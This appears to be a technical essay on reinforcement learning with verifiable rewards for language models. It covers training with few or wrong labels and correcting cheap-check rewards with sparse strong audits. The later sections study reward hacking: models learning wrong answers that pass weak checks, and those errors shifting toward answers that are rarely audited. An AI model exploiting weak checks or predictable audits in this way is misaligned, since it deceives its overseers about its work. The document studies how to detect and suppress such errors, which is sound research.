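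Much of the gain came from more readable answers rather than better mathematics. The untrained model often failed to put its final answer where the checking program looks for it, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried rewarding any answer that the program could read, right or wrong. This reward required no labels, and it raised the score to 65.0%, producing about three-quarters of the whole improvement.

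The results on other models also suggest caution. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks, with the same single problem each time.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |

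The last model had already learned from the long worked solutions of a stronger one, and a single problem gave it only 59% of the full gain. Sixteen problems brought it to 47.9. Later work found similar limits. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that one-problem training worked only where the model was already well suited to the task. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), one-problem training raised a 1.5B model's score from 37.8 to 43.5, compared with 49.6 for ordinary GRPO, and the model often stopped improving early. However, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) claims that one carefully designed problem can improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and can beat larger datasets.

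These gains probably reflect more reliable use of abilities the model already has. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that models trained with RLVR beat their untrained versions when each gets a few attempts at a problem, while the untrained versions do better with many attempts. On that view, a few labels can be enough to make a model usually answer well, but the gains are little evidence of how many labels it would take to teach it something new.

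Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested wrong labels on their single problem. With the original label, 12.8, the model scored 74.8% on MATH500. With 929725, which the model never produced, every answer earned zero reward and the score was 64.4%, about what training without rewards gives. With 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the score was 57.0%. So a wrong label that the model can match is worse than one it can't, and the model can always match a majority pseudo-label.

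Another of their experiments can therefore serve as a rough substitute for varying the observation rate. They replaced the labels of a random share of the 1,209 problems with wrong numbers. If the model never produces a problem's wrong label, that problem gives no update, just like a problem with no label.

| Problems with correct labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35.9 |
| 40% | 34.6 |
| 10% | 31.2 |
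| None, reward for readable answers only | 28.7 |

Measured from the untrained score of 17.6, the model kept 93% of its gain with 40% correct labels and 74% with 10%. Measured from the score reached by rewarding readable answers, it kept 82% and 35%, which better reflects what the labels contributed. These figures may overstate the loss from labels that are merely missing, because the wrong numbers were close to the right ones and the model must sometimes have matched them. The drop at 10% probably comes from training steps in which nine problems in ten gave the model no useful feedback or false feedback. It can't come from having too few correct labels, since about 120 remained and one was enough for a score of 35.0.

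## Language models with a cheap check on every answer and a strong check on some

In the last section, the model received either no reward or a guessed one for a question without a label. Many tasks also allow a cheap automatic check on every answer and a slower, more reliable check on only some. For a program, the cheap check might be a few tests and the strong check the full test suite. For a legal summary, the strong check might be a lawyer's reading.

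Because the cheap check scores every answer, no reward looks missing. But some wrong answers pass it, and training then uses an incorrect reward that only a strong check would reveal. In earlier sections the learner received ⊥ when the reward was unobserved, whereas here it receives a number that is sometimes wrong.

### How accepted errors spread

A cheap check gives the same reward to a correct answer and to an accepted error, so training makes both more common and rejected answers less common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* which of the two gains more. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 20% of the time, an accepted error 30% of the time and a rejected answer 50% of the time. The policy stores one number for each answer, and a larger number makes that answer more probable. A plain policy-gradient step raises the number for the correct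 answer in proportion to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the number for the error in proportion to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the error, which was already more probable, increases its lead.

A neural network uses the same parameters for all answers, so the outcome also depends on what the rejected answers look like. If the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers, errors become more common even when they start out rare. If that change instead favours correct answers over errors, correct answers can come to dominate.

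Moya and colleagues simulated this in a small bandit where the cheap check initially accepted two-thirds of the answers. When errors made up 10% of the accepted answers, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning. The average reward rose in all three cases.

### What the cheap check's record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that studying the training log, however closely, is not guaranteed to reveal wrong answers that the cheap check accepted. Two worlds could have the same model, questions and cheap check, but every accepted answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. If the same training program runs in both with the same random choices, the model gets the same first question, writes the same answer and receives the same reward. The update is then the same, and so is every later step, so the two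 logs are identical. A monitor that reads only the log must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that the check accepts some wrong answers doesn't identify which ones they are. For any accepted answer, the log could be the same whether the answer is correct or wrong, so a monitor relying on the log misjudges it at least half the time in one of the two cases. For the same reason, no update based on the log can be guaranteed to reduce errors without losing correct answers, because any group of accepted answers it makes rarer could be correct. A longer log from the same check doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

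The proof rules out only a guarantee that holds in every possible world. Someone who knows the task can dismiss some worlds using knowledge from outside the log, for instance because an accepted proof contains an obvious contradiction. A strong check provides such knowledge more reliably, since each verdict rules out every world inconsistent with it.

### Correcting the update with random audits

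Moya and colleagues keep the cheap reward and use random audits to correct each update:

1. The model answers a batch of questions, and the cheap check rewards the answers as usual.
2. Each accepted answer gets a strong check with probability p.
3. The program estimates which change in the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common. It uses only the errors that the audits caught and weights each by 1/p.
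4. It removes the part of this change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and subtracts the rest from the update.

Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so a correction that makes accepted errors rarer without changing the acceptance rate must make accepted correct answers more common by the same amount. Their theorem requires the correction to outweigh the pull of the reward from the check run on every answer, and it assumes exact gradients and audits that cover all the errors.

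The experiments used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a task of replacing digits according to a rule. The cheap check examined only part of each answer, and the strong check examined all of it. The model was first trained on examples of correct answers, wrong answers that the cheap check accepts, and answers that it rejects, so it produced all three. Each run then lasted 20 rounds of 16 answers. The table shows results on test questions. The simple correction subtracts the whole estimate, without step 4's adjustment.

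| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Cheap check only | 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple correction | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
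| Simple correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

With the cheap check alone, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, but the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers with the strong check kept 97% of the gain from auditing all of them, and used an average of 72 strong checks per run instead of 293. The results are averages over five runs with 128 test answers each, so gaps of two or three points between the corrected versions mean little.

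The projection in step 4 sped up learning in the early rounds but brought no final advantage. After five rounds, the model correctly answered 85.0% of a separate set of questions, compared with 65.6% under the simple correction.

### What a caught error should earn

Another way to use a strong check is to change the reward of any wrong answer it catches. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two environments. In one, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. In the other, Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B wrote small programs that had to reach a target number from a given set of numbers. Both models had first trained on the cheap check alone until about a quarter of their answers were wrong but accepted. They then trained for 40 more steps of 256 answers each. Strong checks were limited to 33% of the accepted answers in LeetCode and 28%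 in Countdown-Code.

An answer earns reward a if it passes the cheap check and reward b if it is well-formed but fails. In LeetCode, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5. Giving a caught error the reward b, like any other failure, is a surprisingly weak penalty because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. The table shows a group of 16 answers in which four are accepted errors and 12 are failures.

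| Reward for each caught error | Advantage of each error | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With a reward of 0.5, all 16 answers earn the same and the model learns nothing from the group. The audit has cancelled a bad update without putting a good one in its place. Li and colleagues instead use a penalty as far below b as a is above it:

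c = b − (a − b) = 2b − a

In LeetCode this is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, and in Countdown-Code, where a is 1.2 and b is 0.2, it is −0.8. When all the accepted answers in a group are errors, the penalty exactly reverses the group's advantages.

The difference shows up even when every accepted answer gets a strong check. In three LeetCode runs with the reward b, accepted errors still made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of answers in the last ten steps. With a reward of −2.5, there were none in any run.

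The exact size of the penalty matters less than whether it is below b. In a group like the one in the table, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for any reward below 0.5. One run with a penalty of −0.25 also got rid of the errors. A much heavier penalty didn't make up for too few checks. With a budget of 10% and a penalty of −11.5, errors fell to about 2% halfway through the run, rose to 10% by the end, and reached 45% within ten more training steps.

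### Where to spend the strong checks

GRPO's scoring also makes some accepted errors more harmful than others because, as with majority votes, the push on each rewarded answer is stronger when fewer answers share the reward. For a group of 16:

| Answers that pass the cheap check | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 |

An undetected error therefore gets nearly seven times as much push when it is its group's only pass as when it is one of 12 passes. So Li and colleagues audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted answers, until the budget runs out. Suppose four groups have 2, 3, 8 and 11 accepted answers and the budget is a third of the 24, or 8 checks. The first two groups are audited, which takes 5 checks, and the third is audited with probability 3/8, so the average total is 8 checks.

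They prove that this is the best way to choose whole groups by their pass counts, provided that the value of a strong check does not rise with the number of passes in the group. In the first five steps on LeetCode, 55% to 63% of the checks in low-pass groups found an error, compared with 44% to 46% when the rule used a random group order.

The table compares three ways of spending the same LeetCode budget with the same penalty. Each row covers three runs, except the unaudited one.

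| Selection | Accepted errors, last ten steps |
|---|---|
| No strong checks | 53.4% |
| Random single answers | 45.6–55.8% |
| Random whole groups | 36.3–51.7% |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.0–0.2% |

The low-pass rule removed nearly all the errors within about ten steps. It also used about half as many strong checks as the random rules, because the budget is a share of the accepted answers, which became fewer. On test problems, models trained with random group audits gave accepted errors 49% to 62% of the time, up from 15% at the start, while the low-pass rule left at most 0.3%. The share of correct answers was about the same, so the extra accepted errors seem to have replaced rejected wrong answers rather than correct ones. In Countdown-Code, one run with random group audits ended with 50.1% accepted errors, against 0.1% for the low-pass rule, and its test accuracy was 5.3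 points lower.

Good targeting can also fail if the budget is too small. With checks on 10% of the accepted answers in LeetCode, the low-pass rule left errors at 40% and 45% in two runs, but checking 20% brought them below 0.3%.

There are probably better ways to choose groups than the low-pass rule. Li and colleagues also tried picking groups by the corrective advantage gap from the last section, computed with the true verdicts. In Countdown-Code this matched the low-pass rule with 648 checks instead of 1,403. In practice the true verdicts aren't known until the checks are run, so this shows only how many checks a good predictor could save.

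### Why random audits at a third were too few

A short calculation explains most of the failure of random audits. If each accepted error has a chance p of a strong check and earns c when caught, its average reward is

a − p(a − c)

In LeetCode, with p = 0.33 and c = −2.5, the average reward for an accepted error is 3.5 − 0.33 × 6, or about 1.5, which is still three times the 0.5 for an honest failure. The average falls below 0.5 only if p exceeds (a − b)/(a − c), which is one half for the reflected penalty. Random audits of whole groups have the same threshold. When a group's accepted answers are all errors, an audit reverses the training push towards errors, so auditing a third of such groups leaves a net push towards errors one third as strong as the original.

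Economists apply this calculation to crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that writes answers and an auditor that reviews them. Misbehaviour lowers the model's expected reward when the chance of an audit, multiplied by the difference between the rewards for passing and failing it, exceeds the gain from misbehaving. In theory, a heavier penalty can therefore make up for rarer audits, but GRPO's normalisation limits this trade, as the runs with −11.5 showed.

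Li and colleagues made a similar prediction for each design by adding up the advantages of all accepted errors on about 1,000 questions at the starting checkpoint. They expected errors to die out if the total was negative and to persist if it was positive. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it beforehand. The size of the total was a worse guide than its sign. A more elaborate rule improved the total but did worse in training than the low-pass rule.

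### Why weighting by 1/p saturates

The standard remedy from the theory of random hiding is to weight what the audits find by 1/p, so that the average reward equals its value under a full audit. In Countdown-Code with p = 0.28, a caught error would earn

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94

This works for the rewards themselves, but it fails once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because the one huge negative reward also greatly increases the standard deviation. In a group of eight, a single answer's advantage cannot fall below −2.47, however large the penalty. The other seven answers, including any errors the audit missed, get positive advantages.

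Suppose a group of eight answers contains four accepted errors and four failures, and each accepted answer is audited with probability 0.28. The push on errors is the sum of their advantages divided by the group size. The last two columns show this push with and without division by the standard deviation.

| Errors caught | Probability | Push, normalised | Push, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
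| 0 | 27% | +0.468 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 42% | −0.083 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 24% | −0.212 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.330 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.54 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.25 |
| Full audit | | −0.468 | −0.25 |

Without normalisation, each caught error adds the same amount, and the average matches a full audit exactly. Normalisation shrinks the large corrections but leaves the push towards errors at full strength in the 27% of cases where the audit catches nothing. The average is then slightly positive, so training still weakly favours errors.

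The training runs match the table. Accepted errors fell to 0.8% of answers in one Countdown-Code run with weighting by 1/p and no normalisation, but stayed at 19.1% with normalisation.

### The cost of a noisy correction

A designer can avoid saturation by dropping the normalisation or by applying the weight after it. Li and colleagues take the second method from a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch*. Sakib and colleagues report that they trained no model, and instead used recorded attempts at software tasks to test how accurately audits of some attempts could estimate the training signal from the full test suite. Their correction computes a group's advantages once with the cheap rewards and once with the audited ones, then multiplies the difference by 1/p. To make the estimate less noisy, they favour groups with many passes. The low-pass rule does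 the reverse because it is meant to change the update as much as possible per check.

Both methods reduced accepted errors in Countdown-Code to about 2% or less. But in three runs each, with about the same number of strong checks, their models answered fewer test problems correctly than models trained with the low-pass rule. The gap was 6.1 to 11.8 points for weighted rewards and 8.0 to 11.5 points for weighted advantages.

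Li and colleagues ran the full audit that both methods imitate, with the reflected penalty. Its test accuracy was within about two points of the low-pass rule's in all three runs, so the target was not the problem. The remaining explanation is noise in the estimate, which follows the (1 − p)/p formula from the theory of random hiding. In a group of eight with four errors, a full audit gives each error an advantage of −0.94. The weighted version gives +0.94 in the 72% of cases where the group isn't audited and −5.75 in the rest. The average is still −0.94, but most updates point the wrong way and the rest are six times too strong.

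Such swings would cancel over many small steps if each step were proportional to its gradient estimate, but training clips large gradients and rescales them with an adaptive optimiser. Li and colleagues did not establish which part of the randomness causes the harm. Part of the gap came from answers that reached the length limit, but almost none of them became correct when allowed to run to twice that length.

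The weighted correction did better when groups with few passes were more likely to be audited. It recovered 6.8 points in one run and came within 1.2 points of the low-pass rule. However, setting the audit probabilities took 5,250 strong checks beforehand, more than three times the 1,498 used in training.

The low-pass rule is biased because it usually leaves errors in groups with many passes unpenalized. But its updates are steady, and in Countdown-Code its accuracy was within two points of the full audit's with 28% of the checks. In LeetCode the weighted advantages did about as well as the low-pass rule, but test accuracy there barely changed even when errors were very common, so the comparison is not very informative.

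Training only on the audited groups also removed the errors in one Countdown-Code run, but the model's responses kept getting longer, and 34% of its test responses contained no answer. Skipping unlabelled questions, as advised in the last section, is therefore somewhat risky when the skipped groups are not a random sample.

### Why the two papers disagree about random audits

Moya and colleagues found that auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers worked very well, while Li and colleagues found that auditing a random third had almost no effect. The two experiments differ in several ways.

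| | Moya and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 and 4 billion |
| Task | Replacing digits by a rule | Programming and number puzzles |
| Accepted errors at the start | 39% | About 25% |
| Answers during training | 320 | 10,240 |
| Effect of a caught error | A separate correction to the update, weighted by 1/p | A fixed penalty in place of its reward |

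The last row probably matters most. With a fixed penalty, halving the audit rate halves the total punishment. Moya and colleagues weight their correction to make up for a lower audit rate, and their program then scales it to be at least as large as the update it opposes. Li and colleagues also suppressed errors with random audits when they weighted by 1/p without normalisation, so both papers support the view that random selection can work if the correction is strong enough.

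The task partly explains why only the smaller experiment did this without a visible loss of accuracy. The small model had just seen demonstrations of the correct method, and almost any answer that stopped being an error could become correct. In Countdown-Code, even the low-pass rule left nearly half the test answers wrong, so a noisy update could disrupt much more.

Li and colleagues also tried the projected correction in Countdown-Code, and it failed. The original form wrecked the model in a single step, perhaps because they trained all the parameters, whereas Moya and colleagues trained only a small added set. With an adapted version, accepted errors rose to 64.8%, compared with 15.2% without the projection. These are single runs of an altered method, so they don't refute the original result, but they suggest that it depends on details that may not carry over to a larger model. Neither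 paper tested a large model or a strong check that was actually expensive.

### Auditors that stop auditing

So far the audit rate has been a setting that the designer picks. Agarwal and colleagues let a second model learn when to audit, and their analysis shows why this is unstable. Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.5 for flagging a good one and pays 0.1 for each audit. If a share s of the answers is good, an audit is worth

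(1 − s) × 1 − s × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.5s

The auditor's expected reward for auditing is negative when more than 60% of the answers are good. Training then makes the auditor audit less, so bad answers are rewarded again and become more common until auditing is worthwhile. Harsher penalties for the answering model don't stop this cycle, because they make bad answers rarer and auditing less rewarding.

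A minimum audit rate breaks the cycle. Suppose a good answer gets a reward of 1, a bad answer that is caught gets −1, and a bad answer also gains the model 0.5 from the rest of its training. Being caught lowers the reward by 2, so audits deter bad answers if their probability is above 0.5/2, or 25%. If slightly more than a quarter of all answers get a strong check at random, regardless of the auditor's preference, bad answers never become worthwhile, even when they are so rare that most checks find nothing.

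Agarwal and colleagues tested a different remedy, in which a controller changes the rewards of both models during training. On held-out programming tasks, wrong attempts fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of answers, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a second benchmark the model again made fewer wrong attempts, partly because it more often declined to answer, but it solved fewer tasks than with a simple fixed reward. Each result comes from one training run. The program also ran the real tests on every answer to assign the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when strong checks are scarce.

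### What never enters the update

An agent in active reinforcement learning can stop asking for rewards once it has learned enough, because its goal still counts the rewards it doesn't see. Language model training has no equivalent goal. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable, not that the model reasons about rewards. In that sense, an error that the cheap check accepts and that escapes the strong check has the same incentive as a correct answer, even if the designers' score counts it as a failure, because the update doesn't include that score. If the strong checks stop while the cheap check keeps supplying rewards, training therefore continues to reward the errors it accepts.

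Whether an answer gets the strong check should therefore be unpredictable from the question. Suppose a designer using LeetCode's rewards can audit 60% of accepted answers. If the designer chooses them at random, an accepted error earns an average of 3.5 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.1 on every question, less than an honest failure. If the designer instead audits every answer in some programming languages and none in the others, the number of audits may be the same, but an accepted error in an unaudited language still earns 3.5. The question specifies the language, so the network can learn to solve problems in one language and produce accepted errors in another. What it learns in the audited languages may partly carry over to the others, as the watering robot's learning did between the two halves of its room, but the robot's treatment of the cacti shows that this is unreliable. Weighting by 1/p can't help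 either, because p is zero for the unaudited languages.

The low-pass rule picks groups after the model has answered, which makes it harder to predict than a rule based on language. Still, difficult questions tend to have few passes, so easy ones rarely get a strong check. In the LeetCode runs where a caught error earned b, accepted errors moved towards the groups that were rarely audited. The share of accepted errors in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%, and auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes then found no more errors than auditing eight at random. With the reflected penalty, the errors disappeared before this shift could happen. Li and colleagues followed the runs for only 40 steps, so it is unknown whether the errors would have returned.

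Reserving some strong checks for random audits guards against this, because every accepted answer then has some chance of getting one. Random audits also measure the error rate directly, which targeted audits can't do because they focus on the answers most likely to be wrong. If strong checks on 300 randomly chosen accepted answers find no errors, the true error rate among accepted answers is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

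That figure covers only the errors that the strong check can detect. Both papers assume that its results are correct, but the argument about identical logs applies to the strong check too. If some wrong answers pass both checks, auditing more answers will not reveal them, and training will favour them over the errors that the strong check catches.
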